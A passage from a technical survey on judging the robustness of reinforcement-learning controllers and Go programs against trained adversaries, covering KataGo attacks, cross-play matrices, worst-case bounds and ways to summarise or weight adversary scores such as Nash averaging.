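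Repeating the attack against this defended version produced an adversary that used a different method. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games when the defended program played without search, and 95.7% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. Amateurs could beat this adversary, so it had found a particular weakness in KataGo without becoming a strong player.

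KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The ring adversary then lost all 50 games against a version released in May 2023. After the adversary trained further against the new versions, it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo used far more search than in the earlier 50.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training adversaries against the resulting Go programs. The first defence was KataGo's continued training on positions from known attacks. The second was nine rounds of training in which the program learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved program. The third was a new program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design.

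| Defended program | Adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New method, without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring capture | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring capture | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Last adversary of the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
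| Program after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring capture | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds are the closest parallel to a cross-play matrix, because Tseng and colleagues played every version of the program against every adversary. The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, so a row containing only those adversaries would have suggested that the defence worked. The separately trained adversary had never played the intermediate versions, but it beat the final program in 81% of games at 512 positions per move. Its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.

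The defences did have some effect. The same adversary won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions, and more training did not help the adversary. Attacks on the defended programs generally took more computation than attacks on the original. Timbers and colleagues had argued that the effort an attack takes is worth measuring. A chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play has the same worst case as a program that always resigns, but it is much harder to exploit.

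### Final adversaries for robot controllers

*UACER* uses this procedure in robust control. It presents a method meant to make adversarial training steadier by combining several networks' estimates of the return. Following Reddi and colleagues, the researchers freeze the controller after training, train a dedicated adversary against it and report the return against that adversary. They compared their method with four earlier ones, using five seeds for each.

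On a simulated walker, the new controllers averaged 342, compared with 258 for those from the best earlier method. On a hopper, the averages were 97 and 15. On a half-cheetah, they were 313 and 293, with reported spreads of 30 and 42, so this difference could easily be chance.

The comparison leaves out controllers trained without an adversary, on the grounds that they have no adversarial component. But the test requires only a frozen controller, and including them would have shown how much adversarial training helped. Each controller was also tested against only one dedicated adversary, so it is unclear how much lower the scores would have been if the adversaries had been trained with better settings.

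### Thousands of adversaries per controller

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) examines how much these settings matter. It introduces a training method, Advis, and compares it with five others on simulated robots whose sensor readings an adversary can falsify slightly. Each controller faced 2,328 learned adversaries, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200.

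The adversaries were of three kinds:

- Robust Sarsa (432 adversaries) learns to estimate how good each of the controller's actions is, then looks for false readings that lead to bad ones.
- SA-RL (600 adversaries) trains a policy that outputs the false readings directly.
- PA-AD (1,296 adversaries) trains a policy that picks a damaging action, then calculates a false reading that pushes the controller towards it.

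For each kind, the researchers ran a grid search, which tries every combination of listed values for settings such as the learning rate. The grids contain 144, 200 and 432 combinations, so the totals correspond to three adversaries per combination.

The case for such a large search rests on a preliminary experiment. Andam and colleagues trained controllers with six defences and attacked each with 432 PA-AD adversaries, one per combination of settings. For each defence, they listed the strongest 5% of combinations, about 22, and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 that share four combinations have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so the best settings against one defence were often not among the best against another.

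Some of this mismatch may be due to chance, since a second attack on the same controller with new seeds might also produce a different list. The researchers did not report that comparison. Either way, a tester who tunes an adversary's settings against one controller and reuses them on the others will probably overrate the others.

The main results give each method's return without an attack and its lowest return against any of the adversaries:

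| Method | Half-cheetah, no attack | Half-cheetah, worst | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, worst | Walker, no attack | Walker, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
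| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA train the controller alongside a learned adversary, and the other four add a robustness term to the training objective. Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots, though on the hopper it had the lowest return without an attack. WocaR-RL had the highest return without an attack on the half-cheetah and the walker, but the lowest return under attack on all three robots.

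The ranking depended on the kinds of adversary in the test. On the walker, PA-ATLA's lowest return was 4,701 against SA-RL adversaries, 3,737 against PA-AD and 1,624 against Robust Sarsa. Advis's lowest returns against the same three kinds were 2,155, 3,620 and 3,190. A test with only SA-RL adversaries would have put PA-ATLA far ahead of Advis, but Advis came first when all three kinds were included.

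Two choices probably inflate the worst returns. Each return is an interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes, which discards the lowest and highest quarters before averaging, so falling over in a fifth of its episodes might barely lower a controller's score. The researchers also used the full set of attacks to choose each method's training settings, so the reported controllers are those that happened to do well against these adversaries.

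Andam and colleagues also compared ways of ranking controllers, using the returns of five controllers against 432 PA-AD adversaries. They judged one controller the most robust because it had no catastrophically low returns. Ranking by the mean or the median instead gave first place to a controller that failed badly against some adversaries. They therefore recommend the minimum and the tail average, which is the mean of a chosen fraction of the returns, counted from the lowest. These measures can also give different rankings. On the walker, Advis beat SA-Reg for fractions up to 2%, and SA-Reg was ahead for larger fractions up to 10%, the largest they examined.

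This testing took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot for the six methods, or roughly 1,400 hours per method and 36 minutes per adversary. These figures exclude the computation used to choose the controllers' own training settings.

Random search might take less computation than a grid search because it tries only some of the settings, drawn at random. The researchers tested this with Robust Sarsa adversaries against PA-ATLA controllers, drawing 7, 14, 28 or 56 settings. None of these searches found a stronger adversary than the grid search did, but the larger ones came close. This is roughly what we would expect from simple probability. If 5% of settings produce a strong adversary, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 30% with 7 draws and 94% with 56. If only 1% do, the chance with 56 draws is 43%.

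### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that the controller has a weakness, but an attack may fail either because the controller is robust or because the adversary learned badly.

Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess program at several stages of its training. Their adversary beat the version saved after 50,000 training updates but none of those saved after 100,000 or more. The later versions were still far from perfect, since even with search they could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess program. The researchers concluded that their adversary had never won a first game against these versions to learn from. Repeated runs gave similar results, so more seeds would probably not have helped.

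Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in Go by first training their adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo that used no search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search.

In the nine rounds of Go training, three adversaries did relatively poorly against the versions of the program they had trained against, so those versions looked more robust than the others. The last adversary trained for longer and beat every version. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the three adversaries had become stuck during training, much like the wind that settles at w = 1 in the crosswind game.

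### Worst cases that mathematics can settle

In small games, problems with few states, and linear-quadratic problems, the true worst case can be calculated exactly, without training an adversary. In a linear-quadratic problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the inputs, and the score is a sum of squares.

Suppose a vehicle is a distance xₜ from its line at step t. The controller corrects a fraction k of the error, and the adversary adds a push wₜ:

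xₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)xₜ + wₜ.

The vehicle starts on its line, and the score is minus the sum of all the xₜ². The adversary class contains every sequence of pushes whose squares add up to at most 1. Write f = 1 − k for the share of the error that remains after a correction, and ‖x‖ for the square root of the sum of the xₜ². The triangle inequality gives ‖x‖ ≤ |f|‖x‖ + ‖w‖, and since ‖w‖ is at most 1, every controller with |f| < 1 satisfies

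‖x‖² ≤ 1/(1 − |f|)².

A long enough series of small pushes can get arbitrarily close to this limit. The pushes must all go in the same direction if f is positive and alternate in direction if f is negative. The true worst case is therefore −1/(1 − |f|)².

| Controller | One push | 100 equal pushes, same direction | 100 equal pushes, alternating | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | −1.33 | −3.95 | −0.45 | −4 |
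| k = 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| k = 1.5 | −1.33 | −0.45 | −3.95 | −4 |

The controllers with k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 have the same true worst case, but the pushes that do most harm to one do least harm to the other. If the matrix's only columns were the single push and the alternating pushes, the row minimum for k = 0.5 would be −1.33 instead of −4. For linear machines with many positions and velocities, standard software computes the corresponding limit, which is the quantity that H-infinity control is designed to keep small. Alternating training can be unstable in linear-quadratic problems when searching for a good controller, but that does not affect this calculation, which takes the controller as given.

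For neural-network controllers, mathematics usually provides only a bound. A proven lower bound would complement a trained adversary, because the true worst case has to lie between the bound and the adversary's score. One approach starts by calculating limits on the controller's output that hold for every permitted false reading. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, relate changes in the controller's behaviour to the return it can lose:

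normal return − worst-case return ≤ 2RD/(1 − γ)².

Here R is the size of the largest reward in one step and γ is the discount factor. D, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much the worst false readings change the controller's choice of actions, averaged over the states it visits. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 20,000RD. But discounted returns lie between −100R and 100R, so the loss cannot exceed 200R, and the bound is informative only if D is below 0.01. The researchers use such bounds to design training objectives, for which a loose bound can still be useful.

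*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar bound for an attacker who takes control of another agent with probability ε at each step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the attack can change the victim's expected return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0.99, that limit is 20,000ε, but the return itself cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore useful only if the attacker is in control for fewer than one step in 200 on average.

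## Reducing a row of scores to one number

A cross-play matrix gives each controller a row of scores, one per adversary. To rank controllers, researchers usually reduce each row to a single number, and how they do this can change which controller ranks first. A made-up matrix with three controllers and four adversaries illustrates this.

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 | Adversary 4 |
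|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Controller B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 60 |
| Controller C | 20 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

C has the highest score against adversaries 2, 3 and 4 but does very badly against adversary 1. A does similarly badly against adversary 4. B never does well but never fails.

### Four summary scores

Let Jᵢⱼ be the score of controller i against adversary j, and let n be the number of adversaries. The mean is

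(Jᵢ₁ + Jᵢ₂ + … + Jᵢₙ) / n.

The mean of a row is the score to expect if the adversary is chosen at random and every column is equally likely. C has the highest mean at 76.25, followed by A at 70 and B at 63.75.

The minimum, minⱼ Jᵢⱼ, is the lowest score in the row. It is the score to expect against an attacker who knows which controller is running and picks the most damaging of the n adversaries. B has the highest minimum, at 60, compared with 20 for C and 10 for A.

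The tail average, or CVaR, lies between these two. The tester chooses a fraction α and averages the lowest αn of the row's n scores. With α = 1/2, B averages 62.5, C 57.5 and A 50. If αn is not a whole number, the last score counts in part. With α = 3/8, the tail covers one and a half columns, so A's tail average is (10 + ½ × 90)/1.5 = 36.7. Setting α = 1 gives the mean, and α = 1/n gives the minimum. In this matrix B leads C for every α below 7/12 and C leads above it, so a tester who chooses α after seeing the scores can choose the winner.

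The game-weighted score treats the matrix as a game in which one player picks a controller and the other picks an adversary. Neither sees the other's choice, and both may randomise. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the adversary player's best probabilities, those that make the highest expected score of any controller as low as possible. The game-weighted score of controller i is then

q₁Jᵢ₁ + q₂Jᵢ₂ + … + qₙJᵢₙ.

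The example is small enough to solve by hand:

1. Suppose the controller player uses C with probability c and B otherwise. The expected score is 65 − 45c against adversary 1, 65 + 30c against adversaries 2 and 3, and 60 + 35c against adversary 4.
2. Raising c helps against adversary 4 and hurts against adversary 1. The lowest score is therefore highest where 65 − 45c = 60 + 35c, at c = 1/16. The controller player then expects 62.19 against adversaries 1 and 4, and 66.88 against the other two.
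3. Suppose the adversary player uses adversary 1 with probability x and adversary 4 otherwise. B then expects 60 + 5x and C expects 95 − 75x. These are equal at x = 7/16, where both are 62.19 and A expects only 45.

The controller player can guarantee 62.19 by playing B with probability 15/16 and C with probability 1/16. The adversary player can prevent anything higher by playing adversary 1 with probability 7/16 and adversary 4 with probability 9/16. The value of the game is therefore 62.19, slightly more than the 60 that B alone can guarantee.

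B and C have the same game-weighted score because a player has a reason to mix two options only if they do equally well against the opponent's mixture. The score therefore cannot help a tester choose between B and C, and a tester who used C alone because of the tie could end up with 20. The 62.19 figure is relevant if the operator can switch controllers at random between episodes and keep the draw secret. For one fixed controller that an attacker can study, the minimum is the better guide.

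All four summaries start from cell averages, so they can miss rare failures within a cell. A controller that scores 100 in 19 episodes out of 20 and 0 in the other has a cell average of 95. If it does this against every adversary, all four summaries are 95. A tail average over single episodes would reveal the failures, since the worst 5% of episodes average 0.

### Duplicate adversaries

If the tester adds eight copies of adversary 2, making twelve columns, some of the summaries change considerably, even though the copies add no new behavior.

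| | Mean, 4 columns | Mean, 12 columns | Worst half, 4 columns | Worst half, 12 columns | Minimum, both | Game-weighted, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 83.3 | 50 | 76.7 | 10 | 45 |
| B | 63.75 | 64.6 | 62.5 | 64.2 | 60 | 62.19 |
| C | 76.25 | 88.75 | 57.5 | 82.5 | 20 | 62.19 |

The tail average, taken here over the worst half of the scores, is as vulnerable to copies as the mean. B had the best tail average before the copies were added and has the worst afterwards, because harmless copies now fill most of the tail.

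A tester can give any of the three controllers the highest mean by choosing which adversaries to copy. With eight copies of adversary 1, A has the highest mean at 83.3, compared with 64.6 for B and 38.75 for C. With six copies each of adversaries 1 and 4, B has the highest mean at 62.8, compared with 62.2 for C and 55 for A.

Duplicates also arise by accident. Training runs with different seeds may produce the same attack, and an adversary saved at ten stages of one run may hardly change between them. A large search over training settings can produce hundreds of adversaries that all push the robot the same way. The mean then reflects how often the training procedure produces each attack, which may differ from how often a controller will encounter it.

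The same problem affects leaderboards for language models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) describes simulations in which adding a copy of a model raised its rank by about eight places on average, for some models on some leaderboards.

### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed the game-weighted score as a remedy and called it Nash averaging. They begin with three programs that average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a slight variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking.

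Their method has one form for programs that play each other and another for programs that face a set of tasks. The second form suits a cross-play matrix, with controllers as the programs and adversaries as the tasks. It computes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures where neither player can gain by changing only its own mixture. The adversary player's probabilities give the controllers' ratings, and the controller player's probabilities rate the adversaries by difficulty. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most evenly spread probabilities (the maximum-entropy equilibrium). If the example had a second copy of adversary 4, the two copies would split its probability of 9/16 into 9/32 each, and the ratings would not change.

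Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first with the best programs. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs and too few that tested specifically human skills.

They rescaled each column to run from 0 to 1 because Atari games use different scoring systems. A controller matrix has the same units throughout, so it does not need rescaling. Rescaling would also remove B's main advantage. The lowest score in each column would become 0, and A, B and C each have the lowest score in some column, so all three would have a minimum of 0.

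The tie-break also weakens the protection against copies. Suppose controller P scores 50 against each of two adversaries, while controller Q scores 40 against one and 10 against the other. P is always the better choice and scores the same against both adversaries, so every mixture of them is equally good for the adversary player. The most even mixture gives Q a rating of 25. If the tester adds a copy of the adversary against which Q scores 40, the most even mixture puts 1/3 on each of the three columns, and Q's rating rises to 30. Balduzzi and colleagues state as a theorem that copies make no difference, but this holds in general only if the original game has a single equilibrium, as the game with A, B and C does.

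*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by rating each option on what a player would gain by switching to it from an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that makes these gains as small as possible. It rates Q 40 points below P with or without the copy. A, B and C have only one equilibrium, and their ratings are −17.19, 0 and 0, which are the game-weighted scores minus the value of the game. The method also works for games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum.

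Marris and colleagues call it unsatisfying to rate language models with a simple game of models against tasks, because each model's rating then depends on the hardest tasks. This is much less of a drawback in a robustness test, where the purpose is to find the hardest adversaries.

Other objections do apply to controllers. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the game may use only a few tasks and ignore most of the data. In the example, adversaries 2 and 3 have no weight. The paper adds that ignoring copies leaves no way to give an important task more weight. If a tester includes three columns of ordinary gusts because gusts are common, Nash averaging will treat them as one.

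The ratings can also jump. If B scored 64 instead of 60 against adversary 4, A's game-weighted score would be 42.6. If B scored 66, A's would be 65.3, although none of A's own scores had changed. B would then be weakest against the other three adversaries instead of adversary 4, so the controller player would mix B with A instead of C. The value of the game would rise only from 64.4 to 65.3. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump in this way and prove only that the players' payoffs change smoothly.

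### Near copies and votes

Separately trained adversaries are rarely exact copies. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, argue that rules for exact copies carry no guarantees once a copy contains a little noise. They propose weights that depend on distance, so that similar items share weight and a new item affects only its neighbours' weights.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use a simple rule of this kind for language-model benchmarks. Each benchmark gets a weight proportional to

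1 / Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between benchmarks i and j, and h sets how close two benchmarks must be to count as similar. The sum includes the benchmark itself, at distance 0, so ten identical benchmarks with no other neighbours get a tenth of a full weight each. To test the rule, the researchers listed some benchmarks again under the same scores. This moved models by 0.63 places on average, compared with 1.95 places under equal weights.

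Adversaries 2 and 3 already have identical columns in the A, B, C matrix. If identical columns share one weight and the other columns are far apart, the weighted means are 63.3 for A, 63.3 for B and 70 for C. The eight extra copies do not change these means.

The tester still has to define distance. Lin and Lin compare written descriptions of the benchmarks, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice to the user. For adversaries, the obvious option is to compare columns of scores, but this may merge different attacks. Adversaries 2 and 3 look the same only because A, B and C handle them equally well, and a fourth controller might fail against just one of them. Nash averaging also misses differences that the tested controllers don't reveal, so it works best with a varied set of controllers.

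Other methods treat each adversary as a voter that ranks the controllers by their scores against it. The aim is to find a controller, or a random mixture of controllers, that no other would beat in a majority vote. Such a mixture is called a maximal lottery. Adding copies of a controller does not affect the others' chances, but adding copies of an adversary can change the result because each copy gets a vote. Simple voting is a poor test of safety because it records only the order of the scores. In the example, C beats both A and B by three votes to one, and it would still win if its score of 20 were −1,000.

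*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models, shows that these mixtures can also shift sharply when the make-up of the voters changes slightly. In its example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to both of its rivals, while Spanish-speaking users have circular preferences. The lottery gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each when 49% of users are English speakers, but the whole share goes to model 1 when that figure rises to 51%. To address this, the paper proposes maximising the lowest result across a range of plausible voter groups, so the method again uses a minimum.

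### Should the worst case decide?

The minimum is easiest to justify when the adversary represents a person. A mean weights each attack by a fixed frequency, but an attacker who learns that an operator uses C will choose adversary 1 every time, and one who faces A will choose adversary 4. The frequencies depend on the controller, so no single set of weights is right for every row.

Safety is another reason not to rely on the mean alone, since good tracking on other flights does not make up for a crash. A has a higher mean score than B even though it scores only 10 against adversary 4.

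But the minimum depends on only one score in the row. A controller with scores of 65, 95, 95 and 60 would tie with B on the minimum, even though it scores at least as high as B against every adversary and 30 points higher against two of them.

Liu, Deng and colleagues argue in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) that the worst case may also be rare. An attacker may have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly it can interfere. The most damaging attack is also hard to learn. A controller built for the worst case can be too cautious when the attack is weak or absent.

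Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) also found that choosing actions by their worst outcome can make a controller overly cautious when there is no attacker. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, they studied a controller that works out which true states are consistent with its possibly false readings, then picks the action whose worst outcome over those states is best. This rule provided most of the robustness in two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task.

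How much ordinary performance a controller loses through adversarial training depends partly on the training method. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the attack's strength in each state so that the controller can still recover a set share of the return at stake. With intermediate settings, the resulting controllers withstood a wide range of attack strengths, kept their ordinary performance and did better than controllers trained with attacks of fixed strength. In the 2017 experiments by Pinto and colleagues, training against an adversary improved some robots' performance even when no adversary was present.

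How rare attacks must be for the average to pick the better controller depends on the scores. Suppose adversary 2 represents ordinary conditions, and in a fraction e of episodes an attacker picks the worst adversary for the controller in use. B then averages 65 − 5e and C averages 95 − 75e, so C is better if attacks occur in fewer than 3/7 (43%) of episodes. But if C's score of 20 represents a crash that the operator would value at −1,000, the threshold falls to 2.8%. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether the reward reflects how bad a failure is.

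### Keeping several controllers

Liu and colleagues try to avoid the choice by keeping several controllers and switching between them. They measure performance by regret, here the return lost compared with the best single controller for the attacks that occurred. In the example, B's worst case is only 2.19 points below the value of the game, but an operator who always uses B and always meets adversary 2 loses 30 points per episode compared with using C.

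The method keeps only non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. None of the three controllers in the example is dominated. A is best against adversary 1, and C is best against the other three. B is best against an attacker who switches evenly between adversaries 1 and 4, averaging 62.5, compared with 57.5 for C and 50 for A.

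Training builds the set by searching for a new policy and an attacker against which that policy does much better than any already in the set. Starting from B, the largest such gain is C's 35 points against adversary 4, and the next is A's 25 points against adversary 1. In use, the method picks a policy at random at the start of each episode and gradually favours policies that have earned high returns.

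The researchers compared sets of five policies with three earlier methods on four simulated robots whose readings an attacker could falsify. The table shows results for the new method and for WocaR, which they describe as the most robust earlier method in most of these tasks. The lowest attacked return is the lowest of the average returns measured separately under random noise and three kinds of learned attack.

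| Robot | WocaR, no attack | WocaR, lowest attacked | Five policies, no attack | Five policies, lowest attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,390 | 3,652 | 2,526 |
| Walker | 4,156 | 2,722 | 6,319 | 5,803 |
| Half-cheetah | 6,032 | 4,269 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 3,164 | 5,769 | 4,312 |

The new method did better both with and without attacks, so the two goals do not always conflict. The gains under attack were large for the walker and the ant but small for the hopper and the half-cheetah, where returns varied widely between episodes.

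Switching requires time to learn from experience. In the experiments, the method found the best policy within 800 episodes, but the theoretical guarantee is weaker. With five policies, the average shortfall from the best of them after 800 episodes is at most about 20% of the highest possible return, and lowering this bound to 5% takes nearly 13,000 episodes. Such a delay may be acceptable for a game or a recommendation system, but an aircraft that crashes in its first episode has no chance to adapt. Training also took about twice as long as for the earlier methods. Liu and colleagues prove that for some problems the number of policies needed grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

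### The rock-paper-scissors benchmark

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, argue that neither the average nor the worst-case score is generally sufficient alone. Their benchmark uses 43 hand-written programs from two competitions in the early 2000s. A match has 1,000 rounds, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. To do better than random play, which breaks even, a program has to predict its opponent, and this can make its own choices predictable.

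The benchmark records a program's mean return against the population and the most that any member of the population wins from it. Because the game is zero-sum, the second figure is the row minimum with its sign reversed. The combined score is the first figure minus the second, which equals the mean plus the row minimum.

| Player | Combined score | Mean return | Most that any program wins from it |
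|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 284.50 | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Iocainebot | 250.00 | 255.00 | 5.00 |
| PopRL | 247.02 | 258.00 | 10.98 |
| Biopic | 159.70 | 196.36 | 36.66 |
| Phasenbott | 120.54 | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Random play | −9.31 | 0.00 | 9.31 |
| Always rock | −1,610.20 | −610.20 | 1,000.00 |

Phasenbott has a higher mean than Biopic but a lower combined score, because one opponent beats Phasenbott by more than 100 points. PopRL, which trained against both the population and a copy of itself, was the best learning program in the study, but two hand-written programs, Greenberg and Iocainebot, had higher combined scores.

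PopRL's mean comes from opponents it trained against, and such a mean can be much too high as an estimate of performance against new ones. In another experiment, a related learning program averaged about 220 against the full population after training on it. When it was trained on 33 of the programs and tested on the other ten, it averaged only 120 to 130.

The minimum over a fixed population can also be too high. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight new opponents against each of the 43 programs and kept the strongest of each eight. These opponents won 420 points on average, while the strongest existing member of the population won 316. Testing against only the existing programs therefore revealed about three quarters of the weakness found with the trained opponents.

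For the three controllers in the example, adding the mean and the minimum gives 80 for A, 123.75 for B and 96.25 for C. B stays ahead however many copies of adversary 2 the tester adds. But equal weights are a choice, as Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge, and C would overtake B if the mean received more than 76% of the weight.

### What to report together

A useful results table gives each controller's score without an adversary and its mean and minimum scores across the adversaries, each with a margin of error. It also shows which adversary produced the minimum, since a low score against random noise means something different from a low score against an attacker trained for days.

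A tester who reports the mean should explain how they chose the adversaries and how many are near copies. If some attacks are more likely than others, the tester should state the probabilities and use them as weights. For a tail average, the tester should choose in advance what fraction of the worst scores to include or, better, plot the average for every fraction. A game value is worth adding if the operator can switch controllers at random, and the tester should report both players' probabilities with it.

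Publishing the whole matrix lets readers apply their own weights. An operator who expects to meet adversary 1 in almost every episode should choose A, although A does not rank first under any of the four summaries of the original matrix.

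## Telling a strong controller from a weak adversary

Suppose one training run ends with its controller scoring 80 against its own adversary, and another run of the same method ends with a score of 20. The first controller may be better, or its adversary may be worse at causing harm. Because of this ambiguity, Vinitsky and colleagues chose their training settings using tests without an adversary, rather than following the usual rule of keeping the settings with the highest return, which here would be the return against the adversary. A cross-play matrix is another solution, because it compares controllers against the same adversaries.

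### Row and column effects

Swapping the adversaries between the two runs might give these scores:

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Controller 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Column mean | 70 | 30 | 50 |

The row mean measures a controller's strength, and the column mean measures an adversary's, with a lower mean for a stronger adversary. Controller 1 scores 20 points more than controller 2 against either adversary, and both controllers score 40 points more against adversary 1 than against adversary 2. So 20 points of the 60-point gap on the diagonal come from controller 1 being better, and 40 come from its adversary being weaker.

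In general, let m be the overall mean. The row effect rᵢ is the mean of row i minus m, and the column effect cⱼ is the mean of column j minus m. Each score is then

Jᵢⱼ = m + rᵢ + cⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where eᵢⱼ is the remainder, the part that the averages fail to explain. Here m is 50, the row effects are 10 and −10, and the column effects are 20 and −20. The remainders are all 0, so the top left score, for example, is 50 + 10 + 20 = 80. In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues used the same split for programs tested on tasks. They called the row effect a program's average skill, and the column effect with its sign reversed a task's average difficulty.

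Both effects depend on which opponents are in the matrix. In the earlier example with controllers A, B and C, the column means are 58.3 for adversary 1 and 55 for adversary 4, so adversary 4 looks slightly stronger. Without controller A, the means are 42.5 and 77.5, and adversary 1 looks much stronger.

The row effect also mixes ordinary ability with resistance to attack. In the earlier matrix of three training runs, controller 1 averages 1,700 against the adversaries and the conventional controller averages 2,000. But without an adversary, controller 1 scores 3,400 and the conventional controller scores 2,400. The attacks therefore lower controller 1's score by an average of 1,700 points and the conventional controller's by only 400.

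### Specialised controllers and adversaries

If the two rows are (80, 20) and (20, 80) instead, every row and column mean is 50, so all the effects are 0. The remainder is 30 on the diagonal and −30 elsewhere. Neither controller is better on average and neither adversary is stronger, so the score depends entirely on the pairing.

A large remainder suggests that either an adversary has found a flaw in one particular controller or a controller has adapted to one particular adversary. Four scores are not enough to tell which has happened, because the remainders in each row add up to 0, so a positive remainder in one cell always comes with a negative one in the other. Testing against more adversaries can help. If controller 1 scores about 20 against most of them, it has probably adapted to adversary 1, but if it scores about 80, adversary 2 has probably found a flaw in it.

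How the adversaries were trained is another clue. A controller that trains alongside an adversary often learns to counter it, which raises the scores on the diagonal, as in the swaps by Vinitsky and colleagues. If a tester freezes each controller and trains a new adversary against it, the diagonal scores should be low.

The difference between the diagonal mean D̄ and the off-diagonal mean Ō, used to measure overfitting in the section on joint policy correlation, depends only on the remainder. The row and column effects cancel because each appears once on the diagonal and each set adds up to 0. With n controllers and n adversaries, D̄ − Ō equals the average remainder on the diagonal multiplied by n/(n − 1). In the matrix of three training runs, that average is 1,200, so the difference is 1,200 × 3/2 = 1,800. All three adversaries have the same column mean, and the controllers' row means differ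 by at most 167, so specialisation explains nearly all the variation.

A remainder can also appear without specialisation. Suppose each controller scores half as much against adversary 2 as against adversary 1, which gives rows of (80, 40) and (60, 30). Controller 1 is still better against both adversaries, and adversary 2 is stronger against both controllers, but the remainders are 2.5 and −2.5. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes a similar point about real-world games, where players can have a clear order of strength even though their results do not follow from differences in ratings. Sampling error also adds to the remainder. A tester should therefore check whether the order of the controllers changes from one adversary to another.

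### Transitive and cyclic games

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved a similar split in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* for games in which both players choose from the same set of programs and swapping the two programs reverses the sign of the score. Any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each program has a rating, and the score is the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, every program's gains and losses average out to 0, as in rock-paper-scissors.

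The 2018 paper gives a real example from Go. A version of AlphaGo that used its value network won 70% of games against a version that used its policy network. The policy version won every game against a program called Zen, which won 60% of its games against the value version. Ratings based on average win rates would predict 43%, 73% and 33% for these pairings. Each actual win rate is about 27 percentage points higher, and this excess is the cyclic part.

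In a symmetric game, each program appears as both a row and a column, so it needs only one rating. A cycle needs at least three programs, because two ratings can always account for the score between two programs. A controller and an adversary have different jobs, so each needs its own rating, and a training run that produces a strong controller may produce a weak adversary. Two controllers and two adversaries are enough for a cycle. Suppose controller 1 scores 80 against adversary 1 and 20 against adversary 2, while controller 2 scores 20 and 80. Controller 1 does worst against adversary 2, which does worst against controller 2, which does worst against adversary 1, which does worst against controller 1.

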